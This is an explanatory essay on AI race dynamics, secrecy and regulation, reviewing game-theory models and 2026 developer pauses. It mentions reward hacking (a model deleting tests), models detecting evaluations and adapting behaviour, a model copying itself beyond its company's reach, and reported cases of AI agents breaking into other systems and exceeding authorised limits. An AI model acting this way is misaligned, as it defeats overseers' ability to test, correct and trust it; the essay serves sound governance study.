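# Whether the first builder of advanced AI would be misaligned and unregulated, and who could respond

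## The argument and the terms it uses

Several companies, most of them American, are trying to build artificial intelligence that does nearly all intellectual work better than people. Some writers on catastrophic risk worry above all about whichever organisation succeeds first. They fear that it will have rushed and worked out of sight, and that it may end up with a system that does not do what its makers intend, when nobody else can correct the mistake.

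In this argument, the first builder is the company or state that first has an AI system able to do most AI research, or most intellectual work, better than people. AI research matters here because a system that can do it can help build its own successor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a cycle in which AI systems speed up AI engineering, which produces systems that are even better at it. The cycle may end in an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in capability that could make a lead of a few months permanent. Without an intelligence explosion, being first matters much less, and the argument is less important.

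The argument has four claims.

1. The first builder will have hurried at the cost of safety.
2. It will have worked without outside scrutiny, meaning that nobody independent of it will have examined the system.
3. No law will have bound it to test the system, disclose it or hold it back.
4. Everyone else will learn of the system too late, or will lack the means to do anything about it.

Each of the four claims rules out one check that might have caught an error: the builder's own care, independent experts, a regulator, and other governments. The argument needs all four, because if one were false, somebody could still notice a faulty system and act, though they might miss the fault. Misalignment is not itself one of the claims, but hurry makes it more likely, and the other three conditions make it harder to find and repair.

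The argument comes in two versions. In one, a secretive state runs or directs the project, classifies it, and exempts it from any rules that apply to companies. In the other, a very large private developer builds the system, uses it internally, and chooses how much to tell outsiders. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe two scenarios that roughly match these. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue much as they do now, with little interference. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each scenario as follows.

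| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |

"Lock-in" here means a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that regards loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. In the institute's judgement, a government project does better than a company project on misuse, because it can keep the technology from spreading, and worse on war, because rivals would have more reason to fear it. The institute rates the two the same on loss of control, and its staff do not think that the choice between them settles whether the system will obey.

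### Terms

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. For example, a misaligned coding model told to repair a program until it passes its tests may delete the tests instead. Misalignment doesn't require malice or consciousness. Developers train models with rewards that stand in for what they want, and as Rendall and colleagues explain, capable systems often find ways to get the reward without doing the task. Many different goals also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers can't tell from that behaviour which goal a system has, and may find out only when it meets a situation unlike its training.

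The remaining terms need less explanation.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | An organisation training AI models among the most capable in existence | Anthropic, Google or OpenAI |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks | One system that outdoes the best mathematicians, lawyers and military planners |
| Internal deployment | A developer's use of a model for its own work before, or without, releasing it to the public | Engineers have an unreleased model write code for the next model |
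| Outside scrutiny | Examination of a system by people whom its developer neither employs nor controls | A regulator's staff run their own tests on a model |
| Loss of control | A situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it | A model copies itself to servers that its company cannot reach |
| Compute | The processing capacity that trains and runs AI, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP) | A data centre with 100,000 AI chips |
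| Covert project | An AI effort whose existence or scale its sponsor hides from other governments | A ministry trains a model at a site that it has declared as a weather centre |
| Verification | Methods by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it | Inspectors count the chips in a data centre against a declared total |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) | The proposal that rival states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it | One state warns another that it will disable the data centre behind such a bid |

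Since 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" (two words) to mean AI in general, which makes some official statements sound more dramatic than they are.

Misalignment is different from misuse by a system's owners. If a general orders an obedient system to rig an election, the system is aligned but the general is misusing it. A well-meaning charity, on the other hand, may own a system that quietly pursues a goal of its own. Better alignment research would help the charity but would, if anything, make the general more dangerous. Barnett and Scher also list loss of control and misuse as separate risks, but they measure alignment against humanity's collective interests, so the general's system might count as misaligned too. The narrower definition, which measures alignment against the developer's intentions, keeps the two problems separate.

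An unregulated company is also not necessarily an unsafe one, since it may test its model for a year and guard it well without being legally required to. Even a company that obeys every statute may release a misaligned model, because a model can pass a test by recognising it. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. So a gap in the law is not by itself evidence that the first builder made something dangerous. Anyone making that claim also has to show that the builder was in a hurry, or give some other reason to expect a fault.

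### Where the argument comes from

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom considered whether the first project to reach superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of an edge to dominate the world. He also worried that projects afraid of being overtaken would skimp on safety. He, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman then built a mathematical model of a race with this problem.

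By 2024 the discussion had turned to a race between two named countries, the United States and China. A US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more interesting case, because he used the danger of misalignment as a reason to race. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China doesn't try to keep up and the US government wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that it does. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a careful leader with a large lead would be better than a close contest, and Aschenbrenner has a point there.

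*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) supplies the legal part of the argument. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race, and describes how officials and companies use fear of a foreign rival to argue against rules at home. If he is right, a race weakens the law as well as the developer's caution. Abiri thinks giving up oversight is a mistake even for a government that cares only about national security, because AI capabilities spread too fast for the added speed to give a lasting lead.

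Rendall and two colleagues bring together most parts of the argument in an October 2026 paper. They argue that a race leaves less time for alignment research, draws money away from it, encourages secrecy, and makes regulation harder to defend. They also invoke the "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious one decides for everybody. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A programme that ignores safety moves faster, so it may well arrive first. However, the paper warns about what a race would do and does not predict that the first builder will be misaligned and unregulated. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence.

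### Who leads at the end of 2026

Private American companies lead in AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which of them is ahead depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That is the top score among public models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*; the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Google holds the first two places on Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. In mid-November its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1526 and its Gemini 4 Argon 1522, a difference within the margin of error, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

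Most estimates put China about half a year behind the United States in AI. The research organisation Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every model at the frontier of its capabilities index was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware mentions a projected gap of nine months, based on tighter American rules on chip rental and copying. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind, and many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills alone.

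A gap of half a year is surprisingly small given that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute. 80,000 Hours reports that, based on compute alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind. Much of the difference between the expected and actual gaps comes from distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. If an American company kept its best system for internal deployment, rivals could not distill it, and the lead at the decisive moment might be longer than the public rankings suggest.

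All of this favours the private version of the argument over the state version, at least for now. The leading developers are companies, and Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. A ranking of released models would miss a covert project. A covert Chinese project is fairly unlikely to be in the lead because China is short of chips, but a covert American project would not face that shortage.

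State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* sets out the prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and cites a Stanford report that the performance gap has effectively closed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 18-point gap between Claude and Kimi. Even if the prediction came true, a laboratory could top the leaderboard for a month and still be far from building a system that does most AI research better than people.

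Who builds advanced AI first would also affect how easily others could watch the builder. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. An American first builder would probably be a company every government already knows, while a Chinese one could be any of a much larger group.

The length of the lead also matters for the claim about hurry, because a leader can use those months to work on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over China's, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

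### How the four claims combine

An argument with several plausible steps tends to feel more probable than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four claims has a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so at least one is probably false even though each is likely to be true.

But the claims are not independent. Outside experts cannot examine a secret project, regulators cannot apply a law to a system they don't know about, and other governments learn of it late. Secrecy also keeps out critics who might have told the builder to slow down. Because secrecy makes several of the claims more likely at once, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance that all of them are true.

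A second set of invented numbers gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let there be a 60% chance that the first builder is secretive. If it is, each claim has a 90% chance of being true; if it is open, each has only a 40% chance. Taken alone, every claim still comes out at 70%, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. The chance of all four together is now

0.6 × 0.9⁴ + 0.4 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.40.

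So the joint probability rises from 24% to 40%, even though no single claim has become more probable. It cannot exceed 70%, because the claims together cannot be more probable than the least probable one.

Some influences have the opposite effect. A builder that visibly hurries may alarm its rivals into watching it more closely, which makes late discovery less likely. A government project may escape outside scrutiny, but Barnett and Scher allow that it may also find it easier to impose safeguards from the centre. Secrecy is probably the stronger influence, but that is a guess until we examine each link separately. Even the 40% is only the chance that the usual checks are missing. The chance of catastrophe is that figure multiplied by the chance that the system is misaligned under those conditions and by the chance that it can do great harm before anyone stops it.

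## How a race can make the winner less safe

A developer that skips safety work may finish sooner, and a rival that expects this may skip some too. This reasoning underlies the claim that the first builder will have hurried. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) turned it into a small mathematical model. Researchers have extended or disputed that work in many later models of AI races.

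### A race for a single prize

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the outcome, because those teams never finish.

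A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e = 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score. That is a huge advantage if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.1, and a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

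Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se to it, which is the difference between s for winning and (1 − e)s for watching a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so

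risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, and 0 otherwise.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x and nobody else's. A strong team can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team has to gamble. In equilibrium, safety rises in proportion to capability: s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The strongest team always wins, and the best of n random capabilities averages nµ/(n + 1). That gives

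risk = 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(e(n − 1) + 1)] if µ < e(n − 1) + 1,

risk = (e(n − 1) + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.

If every team knows every capability, only the two strongest matter. Call the gap between them ∆. The strongest team will win, but it has to keep its safety S low enough that the runner-up sees no point in overtaking. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below S − ∆, and its expected payoff would be about S − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)S. The two are equal when S = ∆/e, so the leader can afford that much safety and no more. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, its safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5 the same lead allows a safety of 0.4. The gap between the best two teams averages µ/(n + 1), which gives

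risk = 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e,

risk = 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.

The extra term in the last line is there because a lead larger than e cannot raise safety above 1.

With µ = 1, the formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Enmity e | Teams n | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
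| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this condition, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. This is much less true of AI companies now, because they can look up each other's benchmark scores every week.

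If teams already know their own capability, showing them their rivals' can lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. With e = 1 and µ no greater than 1, both formulas reduce to 1 − µ/(n + 1), so publishing everyone's capability changes nothing. With e = 0.5 and two teams, publishing it cuts the risk from 0.56 to 0.42. A mildly hostile rival won't give up all safety to overtake, so a leader that can see its lead can spend it on safety, while one that can't see it keeps guarding against a close rival that may not exist. With µ = 2, publishing instead raises the risk from 0.19 to 0.23. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and they seldom win. When teams know everyone's, two strong teams that can see they are level still cut safety to compete with each other.

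Whether knowing rivals' progress raises or lowers the risk depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. Two American companies whose owners could live with each other's success may be safer if they can see each other's progress. The United States and China would probably not be safer if each regarded the other's victory as a catastrophe.

More teams usually mean more risk, because the best team's lead over the second best shrinks. The exception is again when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks.

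In all three conditions of the model, the most capable team wins. The race makes that team less safe because it fears its rivals, rather than because the race favors the most reckless competitor. This result depends on every team seeing the same danger and wanting equally to avoid it. A team that did not believe in the danger would take no safety precautions and could beat a more capable rival.

### Whether safety costs speed

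Subtracting s from c assumes that safety work slows a developer down, which a critic can dispute. Some safety work makes an AI system better at doing what people ask, and customers pay for that. Training on human ratings, which alignment researchers helped to develop, helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A developer in a race has no reason to skip such work. In the model, this corresponds to a large µ, and Armstrong and colleagues agree that the risk then falls. They suggest steering research towards methods in which recklessness brings little advantage.

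The objection works well for faults that users notice, but less well for testing how a model behaves in rare situations or holding back a finished model while researchers look for hidden goals. This work bears most on misalignment, but it takes time and customers do not see it.

In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), safety requires more time rather than mainly more computing power, because researchers need to learn things before a more dangerous model arrives. Each laboratory divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, capability research takes 50% of the chips and safety research 5%. Quadrupling the chips for safety makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast. A rule that made every laboratory spend 25% of its chips on safety would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6% if the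 laboratories kept racing. If they all adopted the slower pace that suits them best as a group, it would fall to 4.1%.

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as an illustration. The distinction is useful even without the numbers, because a company can fund a large safety team generously and still give it too little time.

### When the risk-taker bears the loss

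*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts from a case in which a careless developer loses only its own winnings, whereas a disaster in Armstrong's model ruins everybody. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, which follows a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. Pairs of developers race through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize. A careless developer moves s times as fast as a careful one, but loses everything with probability p.

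If the prize is close, it outweighs the profits that developers make along the way, so this comparison leaves them out. Two careful developers each get half the prize. Two careless developers each get half the prize s times as fast, but lose it with probability p. Together, they do better by being careful if s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/s.

Care spreads through the population only under a stricter condition. A careless developer gets the whole prize, worth s(1 − p), against a careful rival and half of that against a careless one. A careful developer gets 1/2 against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. The careful developer's total across the two encounters is higher only if 3s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

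With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the developers gain as a group from rushing, and above 78%, each has enough reason individually to be careful. Between the two, all would be better off careful, but carelessness spreads. Han and colleagues want regulation to slow developers down only in this range. When the prize is very far off, steady profits matter more than finishing first, and careful strategies do better. Developers who believe the prize is near therefore have more reason to be careless, even if they are wrong.

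Han and colleagues report that the results also hold when the racers share the setback, but they measure welfare by the racers' average payoff. An investor may reasonably accept a 30% chance of losing a prize, but a 30% chance of losing control of an AI system would also affect people who haven't invested in it. If the model included those people, rushing would count as good for everyone under a narrower range of conditions.

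Who competes with whom can matter too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks, so that each developer competes only with its neighbours. A regular grid made almost no difference, but there was much less careless play on networks with a few highly connected developers and many poorly connected ones. The paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through its highly connected developers. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, where a handful of companies all compete directly with one another.

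### People and language models playing the game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this race. In each round, a player chose either "Safe", which moved them one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead when it ended won a prize. A winner who had played Unsafe could then lose everything. The probability of this rose with their share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Losers kept their earnings regardless of how often they had played Unsafe.

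Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who disliked risk in a separate test would play more safely throughout. The data supported neither prediction. This is a problem for the evolutionary models. In the researchers' own model, at its standard setting, unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Its results resemble the players' behaviour only when a lot of random behaviour is added.

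Instead, the players responded to each other. In the two fullest analyses, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The result was statistically significant in one of those analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

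*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who chose them more often tended to finish ahead. In Armstrong's model, each team cuts corners as much as its position demands, and the most capable team wins. But real players also differ in temperament, so a race favours those more willing to take risks.

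Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5, 17% for GPT-5-nano and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These rates are weak evidence about the models' characters. In a test of its understanding of the game, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its play also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with single letters.

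### Races in which rivals can respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, but real companies watch each other and adjust, which may make a race easier to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and try to explain why such an agreement would be so hard to get.

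In one model, two firms each develop at full speed until they decide to stop for good. The further the leader gets, the higher the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The race must end at some point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and the hazard eventually outgrows the profit from further development. Once the hazard has done so, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see it is developing alone and stop too.

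That reasoning holds only if each firm quickly learns when the other stops and trusts the other somewhat. If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival races on, so the race sustains itself and is certain to end in disaster. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic that will never stop. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can then do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

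Other economists and political scientists have relaxed different assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race in which competitors can learn more about a risky technology by waiting. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how unequal states invest in safety when they are unsure of each other's capabilities.

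In a second model, from September, firms can slow down without stopping. Each firm in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) chooses any speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances by itself at a speed g, below 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that limit a disaster may happen at any moment. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms are "racing" if both always go at full speed, and "pacing" if they keep their capability level with safety research.

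Let λ stand for the danger of a race, expressed as a constant hazard. The outcomes are then as follows.

| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing for ever |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth both firms get if both race. If the danger is below this limit, the firms would rather both race than both slow down. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps going. A firm will slow down against a rival that never does only if the danger exceeds this limit.

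The middle region looks most like the situation Hassabis and Amodei described. For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so λ = 0.9 falls in this region. Both firms would earn more by pacing. Yet in a case Fudenberg and Koh work through, a slight leader facing a determined racer gets 0.3396 if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races at once. A difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

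The model also implies, oddly, that a moderately dangerous technology is worse than a very dangerous one, because firms restrain themselves only when the danger is great. The firms in the model consider only the danger to their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

Their last result concerns internal deployment, where a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay L, when it releases the model. A firm that secretly speeds up then builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. Pacing is impossible in the lowest region whatever the delay, survives any delay in the highest, and survives only a short delay in the middle. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, their formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.6, roughly the time in which a racing firm would triple its profits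 if its rival stood still. Outside evaluators who could see unreleased models would shorten the delay and so reduce the temptation to cheat.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model more information often meant more danger. But the teams in that model act only once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they must take. If the race goes on for years, a firm can also use information to match its rivals' restraint, and this seems closer to how companies behave. Secrecy would then keep out critics and regulators and also make the builder more likely to hurry, which links the first two claims of the argument more tightly.

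Gan's model gives some idea of how much a race might shorten the dangerous period. It follows three laboratories from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 if they follow a common rule on speed. The 18 months is another figure from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the competition to match it. The model therefore shows that companies racing at that pace might take almost four times as long if they decided together, but it cannot show that companies will race that fast.

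Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not slow the race in this model either, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

### Whether a shared disaster makes restraint selfish

If an uncontrolled AI would destroy the winner along with everyone else, even a selfish state has no clear reason to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint. They see the problem as one of trust, since each state would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. For this to hold, even the winner must expect to do worse from a race than from a mutual pause. Each government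 must also believe this, and believe that its rival does.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for a state to prefer pausing to racing. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the state wins, and pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −C. Losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if it does not. The important change from Armstrong and colleagues' model is that a disaster can be far worse than losing. The earlier model gave both a payoff of 0 when enmity was highest.

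For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race whose outcome depends mostly on capability, the formulas give two thresholds for C, 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, each does best to match its rival, so whether both pause or both race depends on trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds fall if the winner's advantage is smaller.

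An uneven contest can turn out worse. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader then pauses even if its rival races, and the weaker state races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". A careless project can win because the better one was careful, which no team could do in Armstrong's model.

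The argument for a pause depends heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. At that risk, C only has to exceed 1.6, and human extinction would surely count as more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. But if a government believes racing would bring the same gain in speed with a risk of only 1%, C would have to exceed about 38 in the evenly matched case before the government answered a rival's pause with its own. The disagreement between those who want to race and those who want to stop is thus largely about how likely a disaster is.

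Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of public institutes for AI safety, most of them from 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence that researchers and voters worry, but little evidence of what a president would do on hearing that a rival was six months from superintelligence.

### What the developers did in 2026

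Anthropic behaved much as the models predict in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule S = ∆/e, under which a leader takes only as much safety precaution as its lead allows.

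The events of the following summer fit this pattern less well. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had discovered break-ins by its own models, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

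OpenAI and Anthropic stopped without any promise that rivals would stop too. This is hard to explain with a model in which only a shared catastrophe matters, and easier with Han's. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has to face the victims, its customers and the authorities alone, and it cannot easily sell an AI that ignores its instructions. The managers may also have been alarmed, which no model of pure profit-seeking allows for.

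The pauses were a small sacrifice compared with what the argument would require. The summer pauses lasted weeks, much less than the American lead over China, and the two companies held back at around the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. The flagship releases in November suggest that the pauses did not end the race either.

Each developer paused because it had seen its systems misbehave, which limits how far the pauses count against the claim about hurry. A misaligned system that behaved well in every test would give its developer no such reason to stop, and finding the fault would take the slow, unprofitable work that a race discourages most.

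## How secrecy removes checks on a private developer

Once a company releases a model, academics, rivals and hobbyists can look for its faults. Until then, only the company and anyone it gives access can examine the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks restricting scrutiny in this way would probably lead to catastrophe if the model were capable enough.

### A few dozen judges

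In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers a company that builds AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning in his usage a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The company keeps the system secret for some months. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff know what it can do.
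2. Meanwhile the company uses the system to automate its own research and quickly builds better ones. Because AI does much of the work, fewer people need to know than in earlier secret projects.
3. A few dozen people have to make these systems aligned and find out whether they have succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and government officials reads their reports and decides which worries to take seriously.
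4. The people in charge would like to believe that they haven't taken huge risks and that the methods they approved were sound.
5. They therefore probably end up with a misaligned system that they think is aligned.

Bias alone is not enough for the last step, because even a biased group will notice a system that obviously misbehaves. Kokotajlo distinguishes ordinary alignment failures, which developers can repair as they turn up, from failures that lead a system to stop its developers from noticing and fixing the problem. A single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its developers and has wide permissions inside the company. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few of these failures.

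He gives examples of decisions the small group would face. In one, engineers propose to retrain the system so that they can read its high-level thoughts. Retraining would take a lot of time and money and make the system less powerful, and it might not work. The system also seems to be behaving well already. A group deciding this alone, in the middle of a race, could easily refuse, and nobody outside would know that the engineers had asked.

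A small group working in secret can still judge a risk correctly. Before the first atomic test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations in secret and correctly concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo brings up this episode himself and predicts that the arguments in an AI project will involve fewer calculations and more speculation. This is a good reply because the physicists could work from laws of nature, while nobody can calculate from a training method what goals a large neural network will end up with. When experts can't settle a question by calculation, it matters more how many people can challenge their judgement.

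The argument better supports the claim that secrecy makes a developer more likely to miss a fault than the claim that the developer will probably miss one. Kokotajlo gives percentages for several kinds of misalignment, but they are of little use because they add up to 95% and two of the labels don't appear in his list of kinds.

To remedy this, Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their internal models' test scores and a "safety case", a document explaining why they think they aren't endangering the public. He also wants employees to be free to criticise the safety case in public, and at least 10,000 outside researchers to have closely monitored access to every model in internal use. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would hear from people with no stake in the answer.

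### Whether a company would hide its progress

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons why AI companies, which have mostly built in public, might become secretive. They have built in public partly because having users impresses investors and a famous product attracts staff. Both reasons weaken if AI systems take over most of the research. A company would then need fewer new employees, and it may earn more by using its best system to improve AI than to serve customers.

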